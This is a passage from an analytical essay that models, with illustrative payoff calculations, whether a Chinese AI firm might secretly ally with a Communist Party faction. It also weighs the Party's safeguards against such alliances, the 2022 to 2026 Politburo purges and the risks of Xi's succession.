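A simple model shows how these gains and losses might affect a firm's decision. Suppose a firm that joins a faction gains 10 if the faction wins and loses 20 if it fails, while a firm that stays loyal to the centre gets 2. The units are arbitrary, but a loss of 20 stands for something like losing the company and the founder's freedom. If the faction wins with probability *p*, joining is worth

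10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 30*p* − 20.

This exceeds 2 only if *p* is greater than 22/30, or about 0.73. No faction has close to a 73% chance against Xi while he is healthy and in charge, so on these numbers a firm should stay loyal.

Now suppose the firm already has ties to the patron, and the centre begins to suspect him. If the firm refuses to join, there is still a 30% chance that investigators will punish it and it will lose 20. Loyalty is then worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 20 = −4.6, and the threshold falls to 15.4/30, or about 0.51, even though the firm is no more ambitious and the faction no stronger. Punishing firms for their associations makes loyalty worth less, which can push them towards the alliance the centre wants to prevent.

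The strength of this effect depends on how severe the punishment is. StepFun and Infinigence reportedly had their listings suspended after Chen Jining's fall, which is far from ruin. If a loyal firm risks losing 3 instead of 20, the threshold is 0.68, barely below its starting value. The effect also applies only to firms that already have ties they can't undo. A young company without a patron would probably learn to avoid having one, which is presumably what the centre wants.

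The threshold is just as sensitive to the model's other assumptions:

| Assumption | Firm joins if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|
| Loyal firms are safe | 0.73 |
| 30% chance that a loyal firm loses 20 | 0.51 |
| 30% chance that a loyal firm loses 3 | 0.68 |
| 30% chance that a loyal firm loses 20, but only if the patron falls | 0.66 |
| The centre takes over loyal firms, costing them 10 | 0.33 |
| A victorious faction ruins firms that refused to join | 0.42 |
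| A victorious faction has a 20% chance of ruining its own ally | 0.92 |

The centre can discourage an alliance most effectively by making loyalty safe. A firm that expects the centre to take it over would join a faction with as little as a one-in-three chance of winning. A faction can also make firms more willing to join by threatening those that refuse, but they will take the threat seriously only if the faction looks like it could win.

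The model omits several things that could matter more than the exact numbers. It treats *p* as fixed, although decisive AI would raise it. Suppose a patron has a 40% chance of surviving without the firm's help, and investigators punish 30% of his loyal associates if he falls. Loyalty is then worth about −2, and the firm should join if its help would raise his chance above 60%. The model also leaves out the founder's political beliefs and attitude to risk, and it assumes he has only one moment to choose. A real founder could wait, which is often attractive because he would learn more about who was winning.

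Another omission is what everyone else does. Boix and Svolik (2009), in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, a formal study of how dictators share power, deal with this directly. In their model, a ruler needs a share *κ* of all political power to stay in office and holds *λ* of it himself, so his allies have to supply the rest. A rebellion succeeds if the fraction of allies who desert exceeds

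*ρ* = (2*κ* − 1) / (*κ* − *λ*).

Each ally hears privately, and a little differently from the others, what the challenger is offering, so he can't be sure what they will do. An ally who is exactly undecided puts the rebellion's chance of failing at *ρ*, the share of allies who must desert for it to succeed. If a ruler needs 60% of the power and holds 30% himself, two thirds of his allies have to desert, so the undecided ally gives the rebels one chance in three. If the ruler holds only 10%, the share who must desert falls to 40% and the rebels' chance rises to 60%.

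Boix and Svolik also assume that loyal allies lose their benefits if the rebellion succeeds. Adding this loss to the firm's payoffs lowers its threshold only from 0.73 to 0.69, so the firm should still refuse in both examples. But they assume that no single ally matters much nationally, whereas the desertion of a firm with decisive AI could decide the contest. Such a firm would have less reason to worry about what everyone else was doing.

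### Keeping the bargain after a victory

The faction's promise to the firm is least reliable once the faction has won. It needs the firm until then, but afterwards it controls the police, the investigators and the licences. It also has to deal with a private company that helped overthrow the last leadership and knows how it was done. A new leader might well think it safer to take ownership of the company than to honour the bargain.

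Milan Svolik's *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (2009) examines this problem. A dictator can use his position to take power from his allies, and they can try to deter him by threatening a coup. Unlike generals, a software company can't make that threat, at least not in the usual way.

*Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Meng, Paine and Powell, 2023) distinguishes sharing power from sharing spoils. A ruler who gives an ally money or favours is only sharing spoils. He shares power only if he also gives the ally a way to punish him if he breaks the deal. Saudi Arabia's government gives citizens well-paid public jobs in return for staying out of political organisations, but the jobs give them no way to make the government keep its side of the bargain. A monopoly on supplying AI to the government could be the same kind of gift to the firm, since the new leader could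 cancel it whenever he liked.

The firm might try to keep some power by refusing to hand over the model, releasing improvements a month at a time, or building in a hidden off switch. But Meng and colleagues point out that an ally strong enough to defend its share of power is often strong enough to overthrow the ruler. A leader who found a hidden switch in the system that had put him in power would have good reason to arrest whoever built it. Even if he didn't find one, his police could enter the buildings where the servers are kept.

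The risk of betrayal makes the firm's decision much harder. If a victorious faction would ruin the firm with probability *k*, the firm should join only if *p*(1 − *k*) exceeds 0.73, because the faction has to win and then keep its word. Once *k* passes about 27%, the firm shouldn't join even if victory is certain. This assumes that betrayal is as bad for the firm as defeat, but a leader might take control of the company and leave the founder rich and free, which many founders would prefer to prison.

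The firm can cheat too, and its best opportunity would come before the contest is over. If the faction uses the firm's servers, the firm has a record of whom the faction wanted to investigate and what it planned to do. The firm could sell similar services to a rival, or take the record to the centre in the hope of a pardon and a large contract. If informing is worth 5, a firm that has already joined does better to inform unless the faction's chance of winning exceeds 0.83. A firm that joined because a 0.75 chance looked good enough would therefore do better to inform once the centre made such an offer.

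Neither side can easily monitor the other. Boix and Svolik argue that bodies such as politburos help dictatorships last because regular meetings and agreed rules let a ruler's allies see whether he is cheating them. A conspiracy can't hold regular meetings and keep minutes. A patron who fails to warn the firm about an investigation can say he never heard about it, and a firm that holds back its best model can say the model isn't ready.

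### Bound by the harm they could do each other

Businesspeople and officials in China have found another way to make promises credible. In *The Emergence of Mafia-like Business Systems in China*, Rithmire and Chen (2021) describe a kind of large private business group that they consider closer to a mafia than to an ordinary firm. These groups live by plunder and by obscuring what they own. They grow and survive partly by manipulating the financial system and partly through "mutual endangerment", in which businesspeople and officials could seriously harm each other.

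Rithmire develops the idea in her book *Precarious Ties*, which compares China with Malaysia and Indonesia. According to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, she argues that business and political elites in China and Indonesia deeply distrust each other and draw each other into illegal dealings to keep themselves safe. An official who has taken a businessman's bribes can't report him without incriminating himself.

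The same arrangement could keep an AI firm from informing. In the example above, a firm could gain 5 by going to the centre. Suppose the patron holds evidence of the firm's own crimes, so that half the time the centre also punishes the firm, which then loses 20. Informing is then worth 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 20 = −7.5 on average, and the firm does better to stay in the alliance as long as the faction's chance is above 0.42, compared with 0.83 without the evidence. Guo Wengui and Ma Jian each knew plenty that could incriminate the other, which may help explain why their bargain lasted so long.

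But the threat of mutual exposure works only while both sides have something to lose. A partner who expects to fall anyway gains little by staying silent, as Bo Xilai learned when his police chief fled to an American consulate. The central leadership can also weaken the threat by promising whichever partner confesses first that it will ignore the other's evidence against them.

Victory would also upset the balance. Once the patron runs the Party, evidence against him is much less dangerous because the investigators who receive it work for him, while his evidence against the firm is as useful as ever. The founder would still have some protection if the new leader had strong rivals who could use the information, but those rivals would also make the leader less able to deliver what he promised.

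During a contest for power, the firm and the faction would need each other and could ruin each other, which could plausibly hold their alliance together. It is much harder to see how this mutual threat would protect the firm afterwards. A founder who understood this might demand most of his reward in advance, perhaps as contracts or money held abroad, but large early payments would attract the attention that both sides wanted to avoid.

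### Who could commit the firm

Only the founder or chief executive could realistically make the bargain, because it requires moving computing power and staff to a secret project and explaining the cost to everyone else. A government relations manager can pass on data, as Tencent's Zhang Feng allegedly did, and a senior engineer might be able to copy a model, but neither can promise that the firm will keep helping.

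Ownership makes such a bargain easier at some firms than at others. The founders of DeepSeek and Moonshot hold majority stakes in their Chinese companies, so either man could probably commit his firm without asking the other shareholders. A founder with active state investors would have to hide the bargain from them, because they would have strong reasons to report it.

But the founder couldn't do the work alone. Engineers would have to adapt the model to the faction's records, remove safeguards that got in the way and keep separate servers running. Suppose the faction has a 90% chance of winning if the plan stays secret and no chance if it leaks, and each person who knows has a 2% chance of giving it away. In the basic model, the firm can let at most ten people into the secret before the chance of success drops below the threshold of 0.73. If punishment by association has lowered the threshold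 to 0.51, it can let in 27. So when the centre makes loyal firms feel unsafe, it also makes larger conspiracies worth attempting.

An engineer would face the same danger of prison as the founder, but without the offer of a monopoly on government AI. If he gains 3 from a victory, loses 20 from a defeat and can get 2 by resigning, he should stay only if the chance of success exceeds about 96%. The founder could offer him more money, but sudden wealth among a few engineers would be hard to explain to their colleagues.

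The founder's best option might be to lie to the firm's engineers. Chinese AI companies already work for police forces and ministries, and a patron in high office can supply an official letter and a plausible story about national security. The engineers could then build most of what the faction needed while believing they were serving the state. The story would be much more convincing if the patron ran an agency that normally does such work, like Ma Jian's counter-espionage service, than if he ran the agriculture ministry.

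## How the centre guards against such alliances

An alliance is worth joining only if it can survive the centre's attempts to break it up. The sixth premise, that the centre could not break it up in time, is probably the easiest to dispute while Xi Jinping is healthy. The Party has long experience of guarding against officials who join forces against its leaders, and most of its methods, such as detaining a company's founder, don't require anyone to understand AI.

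### The guards

The centre's oldest safeguard is the ban on factions, which the Party took over from the Soviet Communists. The Central Committee restated it in October 2026, in a resolution on Party discipline. Under the official text, officials may not form cliques, buy support, promise one another posts or become too powerful for the centre to control. They also may not treat the place or policy field they run as "private territory". Forming such a group is itself an offence, so an investigator doesn't have to prove that the group did any harm. The ban also makes recruitment dangerous, because anyone who hears the offer can report it. But the ban is vague enough to cover ordinary friendships, so in practice the leadership decides which groups count as factions.

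The CCDI enforces the ban, but its enforcement is weak partly because local inspectors work alongside the leaders they are supposed to watch. Under the October resolution, higher-level commissions take the lead in corruption cases, and lower ones must report to them on local leaders at least every six months, according to HK01. A provincial Party secretary who was protecting an AI firm might pressure the inspectors in his own province but would find it much harder to stop a case that Beijing was running.

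Inspectors are also getting better tools. They compare company shareholdings with vehicle movements to find officials who secretly meet businesspeople, according to the South Korean news agency Newspim, which was relaying a South China Morning Post story. The authorities claim they can now check some tips in hours instead of months. One area in the north-east uses a DeepSeek model to look for benefit fraud. If inspectors came to rely on a model that its developer ran for them, they would depend on one of the companies they were supposed to watch. Running a downloaded copy would remove much of this problem.

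These searches would probably raise many false alarms, because dependence looks a lot like alliance from outside. Suppose that two out of 1,000 relationships between officials and technology firms are real alliances, and that a system flags 90% of the real ones and 5% of the others. It would flag about 52 relationships, of which only about two would be alliances.

The centre regularly rotates senior officials between provinces and ministries, so a patron loses direct control of the police and investment funds that made him useful to a local firm. Rotation also lets the centre move an official away from his base before investigating him. Ma Xingrui, a Politburo member and former aerospace engineer, left his post as Party secretary of Xinjiang in July 2025, and investigators announced their case against him the following April. But rotation doesn't end private ties. The Straits Times' *China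 probes Politburo member in widest purge since 1976* notes that Ma stayed close to a copper tycoon when he moved from Guangdong to Xinjiang. Because software is easier to move than copper, an AI firm could keep serving its patron wherever the Party sent him.

The centre also divides the coercive forces. The police, state security, the People's Armed Police, the army and the leaders' bodyguards have separate chains of command, so a plotter who wins over one still has to worry about the others. Using data on security forces in 110 countries over fifty years, the political scientist Erica De Bruin finds in *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) that coups are less likely to succeed where rulers balance the regular army with other armed forces. But creating a rival force can anger the army and provoke the coup it was meant to prevent. It can also turn a failed coup into a civil war, because both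 sides have troops.

Sheena Greitens describes another drawback of competing agencies in *Dictators and Their Secret Police* (2016). Rulers who fear a coup want several agencies that compete with one another, but those who fear unrest want a unified one that gathers good information about society. Competing agencies have reasons to withhold what they know. This could matter a great deal with an AI firm, because the CAC might know about its data, the CCDI about its payments and state security about its hacking, without anyone putting the three together.

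Xi has divided the armed forces but controls the most important ones himself. He chairs the Central Military Commission, which since 2018 has had sole command of the People's Armed Police. Local officials could previously call on that force much more easily. The bodyguards also matter, since they carried out the arrests of 1976, and they have little reason to obey anyone but Xi while he is in charge.

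The guards work much better against a long alliance than a short one. Suppose, for illustration, that three bodies each have a 5% chance of discovering an alliance in any month, independently of one another. The alliance would have an 86% chance of staying hidden for a month, but only a 16% chance of staying hidden for a year. If the patron could prevent two of the three from detecting it, the alliance's chance of staying hidden for a year would rise to 54%. A firm and a faction would need months to test each other and adapt a model, so they would probably have to start well before any crisis.

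### What the Party says about capital and politics

The Party has publicly warned of a version of this risk. On 12 January 2026 Xi told the CCDI's annual meeting to watch for officials colluding with business, power protecting capital, and capital infiltrating politics, according to the Hong Kong news service etnet. The CCDI repeated all three warnings in its communiqué two days later. Tracking People's Daily's *What the CCDI Plenary Tells us about China's Anti-Corruption & Discipline Inspection* translates the last as "capital penetrating into the political field". Foreign readers could easily have missed that warning, since Xinhua's *CPC calls for reinforced anti-corruption efforts during 15th Five-Year Plan period* (2026) mentions only collusion between officials and businessmen.

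The January communiqué also lists the fields where inspectors should concentrate: finance, state enterprises, energy, education, academic societies, development zones and public tenders. Technology and AI firms aren't on the list.

In October the Central Committee used the same Chinese phrase about capital in its resolution. The sentence, which Lianhe Zaobao reproduces, makes such cases a priority. It no longer mentions power protecting capital, and adds cases in which political and economic problems are "intertwined". This may mean the leadership now worries more about what businesspeople and officials do with their money than about the bribes themselves. But Party documents reuse a lot of stock language, and one changed clause is weak evidence. Senior figures certainly wanted officials to notice the phrase. The CCDI's deputy head, Zhang Fuhai, repeated it at a press conference the day after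 the meeting (etnet), and Wang Huning of the Politburo Standing Committee used it in the *People's Daily* on 3 November (United Daily News).

A different part of the October resolution covers technology firms. It calls for stronger Party organisations in internet platforms and "technology-innovation" companies, and for higher-level Party bodies to manage those in internet firms. Lianhe Zaobao reports that Beijing had already done this with seven large internet companies, including JD.com and Meituan. AI developers would presumably count as technology-innovation companies, although this passage doesn't single them out. A Party cell that answers to a city-wide committee instead of a neighbourhood one may be harder for a founder to control, but its members might still not learn about a secret project run by a few engineers.

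The Party seems to treat capital in politics as a corruption problem and technology firms as an organisational one. A July 2026 commentary in The Business Times comes closest to connecting the two. It argues that computing power, data and investment funds could become to the AI era what land was to the property boom, but it is about officials and firms enriching each other. Nobody in the leadership has publicly described a firm giving one group of leaders a capability to use against another.

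### The purges of 2022 to 2026

The Politburo chosen in 2022 had 24 members, and four have since come under investigation: the generals He Weidong and Zhang Youxia, Ma Xingrui, and Chen Jining. Only one sitting member was purged in Xi's first term and none in his second. When Ma's case became public, the purge was already the widest of the Politburo in a single term since the arrest of the Gang of Four.

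The Party accused Zhang Youxia, until then the highest-ranking officer after Xi, of disloyalty and of forming "cliques and factions". The published charges against Ma are about bribes and letting his relatives profit from his position, and the authorities haven't explained Chen's case. None of the charges published so far against the four involves AI.

The Central Committee has also shrunk. It had 205 full members and 171 alternates in 2022. According to Global Times' *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026), 162 members and 117 alternates attended the Fifth Plenum in October, or 74% of the original total. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Chinas Führung stärkt Xis Autorität in der Partei* gives a similar estimate and attributes the absences to the anti-corruption campaign. The plenum confirmed the expulsion of 33 people (17 civilians and 16 military officers).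 The Romanian news site Digi24, citing a Financial Times analysis, calls the attendance the lowest since the Cultural Revolution.

The same analysis includes estimates by Minxin Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College, for the campaign as a whole:

| Average per year | Hu Jintao's second term | Xi's third term |
|---|---|---|
| Officials disciplined | 145,800 | Over 800,000 |
| Officials prosecuted | About 5,460 | About 75,000 |

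The number of people disciplined reached a record 983,000 in 2025. Pei estimates that about 7.2 million Party members have been punished under Xi, including at least 632 officials of vice-ministerial rank or above. United Daily News reports that the CCDI's total is 7.922 million since 2012, including 963 officials whose careers the central leadership manages directly. The totals may differ because they cover different periods, and the counts of senior officials use different definitions.

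The Politburo is a better guide to a patron's prospects than the Party as a whole. The Party punishes under 1% of its more than 100 million members a year, many of them for minor offences. Four of the Politburo's 24 members have fallen since the start of 2025, or about 9% a year. A firm with a patron at that level would have roughly a one-in-six chance of losing him within two years, even if he did nothing unusual.

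### Control or distrust?

One reading of the purges is that Xi is in control. He removed the country's two top generals, and there is no public evidence that any unit resisted. He headed the group that drafted the October resolution, and the Central Committee adopted it. Steve Tsang, who directs the SOAS China Institute in London, thinks Xi's grip will only tighten. If this is right, Xi could remove a firm's patron at any time, and the firm could do nothing about it.

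The other reading is that Xi can't trust the people he promotes. By 2022 he had removed nearly every independent leader from the Politburo, so the men who have fallen since were largely his own choices. Tatlow and Feng (2026), in *China's purgemeister Xi Jinping strikes again*, note that Xi himself promoted Chen Jining, whose loyalty nobody had publicly doubted. They suggest that Chen Jining was vulnerable because he had lost his backer, Chen Xi.

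Xi's public statements partly support this reading. In a speech to the plenum, which HK01 published, he said the leadership had eliminated serious hidden dangers in the Party, the state and the army, but warned that many problems and dangers remained and that new ones kept appearing. HK01 also summarises an article in which he condemned officials who profess loyalty while preparing to "jump ship". A leader has good reasons to exaggerate such threats before a major reshuffle, but it would be odd to invent this one if he thought his officials were devoted to him.

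These readings are compatible, and the evidence for both is fairly good. Xi seems able to remove anyone, but that doesn't help him find out what the replacements think. His officials have learned to show loyalty whether or not they feel it, so each purge makes their declarations less informative. For a firm in 2026, his ability to remove its patron matters most. The distrust would matter more if he became too ill to give orders, because the remaining leaders would have spent years watching one another for signs of betrayal.

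### Four objections to the guards

We mostly hear about the networks that failed, so we can't work out from a count of fallen officials how many alliances the CCDI missed. Detection may be slow. If investigators found most such arrangements quickly, the ones we know about should mostly have been short, but Guo Wengui and the counter-espionage chief Ma Jian colluded for at least six years before anyone stopped them. However, they weren't trying to bring down a top leader, and for most of that time the CCDI was much less aggressive than it later became. If any networks have stayed hidden since 2012, none has visibly forced Xi to give up anything important.

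More seriously, the officials who run these safeguards may have patrons of their own. Liu Yanping, whom the CCDI accused of joining Sun Lijun's "political gang", had led the CCDI's inspection team inside the Ministry of State Security. If the accusation is true, the man assigned to watch one security agency was working with a faction in another. Sending important cases to higher-level inspectors helps against local patrons, but only the top leadership is above the CCDI itself.

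The same difficulty appears at the top. The Party's central office shares responsibility for the leaders' bodyguards. Its director is Cai Qi, whom Guoguang Wu lists as the head of a sub-faction. Wang Dongxing held the same post when his guards made the 1976 arrests. The only soldier now in the Politburo is Zhang Shengmin, who led the purge of the army. Infobae describes his promotion as a reward for that work. There is no evidence that either man is disloyal to Xi. But Zhang knows a great deal about his colleagues because he has investigated most of them, so he would be one of the best choices for a firm looking for a powerful ally after Xi.

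Purges also make officials less willing to report problems. According to Digi24, analysts worry that frightened subordinates will pass on only good news. Xi complained in January that inspections were still finding central decisions that officials had ignored or carried out badly. The October resolution encourages members to speak honestly and forbids leaders to punish colleagues who disagree. But it also bans improper discussion of the centre's policies, and a cautious official would probably pay more attention to that ban.

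For AI, the expertise lost in the purges may matter as much as the fear they cause. Those purged include Ma Xingrui, Chen Jining and Jin Zhuanglong, a former technology minister. An official who suspected that a firm was hiding a much better model would need enough technical knowledge to recognise it and enough confidence to tell Xi. He would risk wrongly accusing a national champion, and even if he was right, he might have to explain why he had missed the model for six months.

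Fear can also help the centre, because it gives every member of a conspiracy a reason to confess before the others do. It probably makes officials quicker to denounce a colleague and slower to admit a problem in their own department. An alliance that needed many officials would therefore be easier to discover than one hidden inside a single agency whose chief was part of it.

The fourth and most important objection is that all these guards depend on a leader who can decide which reports to believe and whom to arrest. If he fell seriously ill, the guards could start detaining each other instead of just keeping watch. De Bruin's warning about civil war applies here too, although China's civilian leaders have usually settled such disputes before large forces fought.

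### The 2027 congress and the succession

The Party will hold its 21st National Congress in the second half of 2027, according to Global Times' *CPC plenum concludes, adopting resolution on persevering with full, rigorous Party self-governance* (2026), but little else about it is certain. Many observers expect Xi to take a fourth term as general secretary, which would keep him in office until 2032, when he will be 79. Tatlow and Feng predict this if he stays healthy, but admit that no outsider knows.

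The purges may be connected to the congress. Pei told the Financial Times it was no coincidence that the resolution came a year before the meeting. Hung Yao-nan, a specialist on relations between China and Taiwan, told Lianhe Zaobao that the resolution gives the Party another way to vet officials before then. There is much less evidence that anyone is organising against Xi. In November a Chinese businessman in exile in Tokyo published an open letter urging him to step down, but that isn't evidence of what Politburo members think.

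If Xi stays on, the contest in 2027 will mainly be over who serves under him. An AI firm could help a patron in that contest, most likely by finding compromising information about his competitors. The centre's safeguards are well suited to stopping anything more ambitious, because Xi will be watching closely and the CCDI will be vetting every candidate.

The succession itself is much more dangerous. The Party's constitution leaves the choice of general secretary to the Central Committee and provides no deputy who takes over automatically. Hua Guofeng was first vice chairman when Mao died, but no such post exists today. Naming an heir would give officials a second person to obey, and an heir with his own supporters might try to take power early. Without an heir, several members of the Standing Committee could have similar claims to the post.

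To estimate roughly how often the dangerous conditions would coincide, suppose Xi has a 3% chance each year of dying or becoming incapacitated, which implies about a 17% chance before a congress in late 2032. If one firm were clearly ahead of its rivals for only two months of every year, the chance of a crisis beginning during such a lead would be about 3%. This figure does not account for whether the firm had a willing patron or whether the succession was disputed.

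That calculation is the best short argument that the risk is small, but its inputs are guesses. The probability would be several times higher if AI progress gave one firm a lasting lead. The two events also might not be independent, since a faction that knew Xi was ill could start looking for a firm before anyone else knew a crisis was coming.

### When the faction is the leader's own

The safeguards protect Xi from other people's factions but not from his own, because the investigators and bodyguards who would have to act against it answer to him. A firm seeking the safest alliance would therefore choose his closest circle.

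To count as an ally, the firm would have to give the leader's group something to use against colleagues, not just sell ordinary services to the central government. It might build the leader a private system, outside the normal control of the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection (CCDI) or state security, that read officials' communications and predicted who was likely to desert him. No public evidence suggests that a Chinese firm has done this. Inspectors' use of AI to trace secret meetings is a more ordinary programme, but the same technology could be used to build such a private system.

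Such a system could considerably strengthen one-man rule. In Boix and Svolik's model, a ruler who needs 60% of political power and holds 30% himself can survive if up to two thirds of his allies desert him. If AI raised his own share to 40%, he could survive a rebellion by all of them. The exact figures mean little, but a modest gain in the ruler's own power can leave his colleagues with little ability to restrain him. If he could also identify potential rebels before they spoke to one another, they would find it even harder to act together.

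In this outcome, the common assumption that the Party-state controls Chinese AI firms would be only partly true. The leader could still detain the founder or close the company, but other officials could no longer use their powers over the firm without his permission. If Politburo members wanted to stop the firm from spying on them, they would have to persuade the leader, who would benefit most from the spying.

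The leader might still hesitate. Shih's work on insecure rulers suggests that a firm this useful could look like a threat, and its engineers would know which of his colleagues he distrusted. He could buy similar systems from two firms and have each check the other, much as rulers use armies and guards to check each other. He would then face the problems Greitens describes, because neither firm would have all the data and each would have a reason to discredit the other. He could also move the model and its engineers into a state agency, which would end the firm's independence and perhaps the founder's willingness to cooperate.

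The arrangement would be most unstable when the leader died. The firm would hold files on the people competing to replace him, and several of them would have good reason to destroy the firm. It could not easily stay neutral, and its founder might decide that his best chance of survival was to help choose the next leader.
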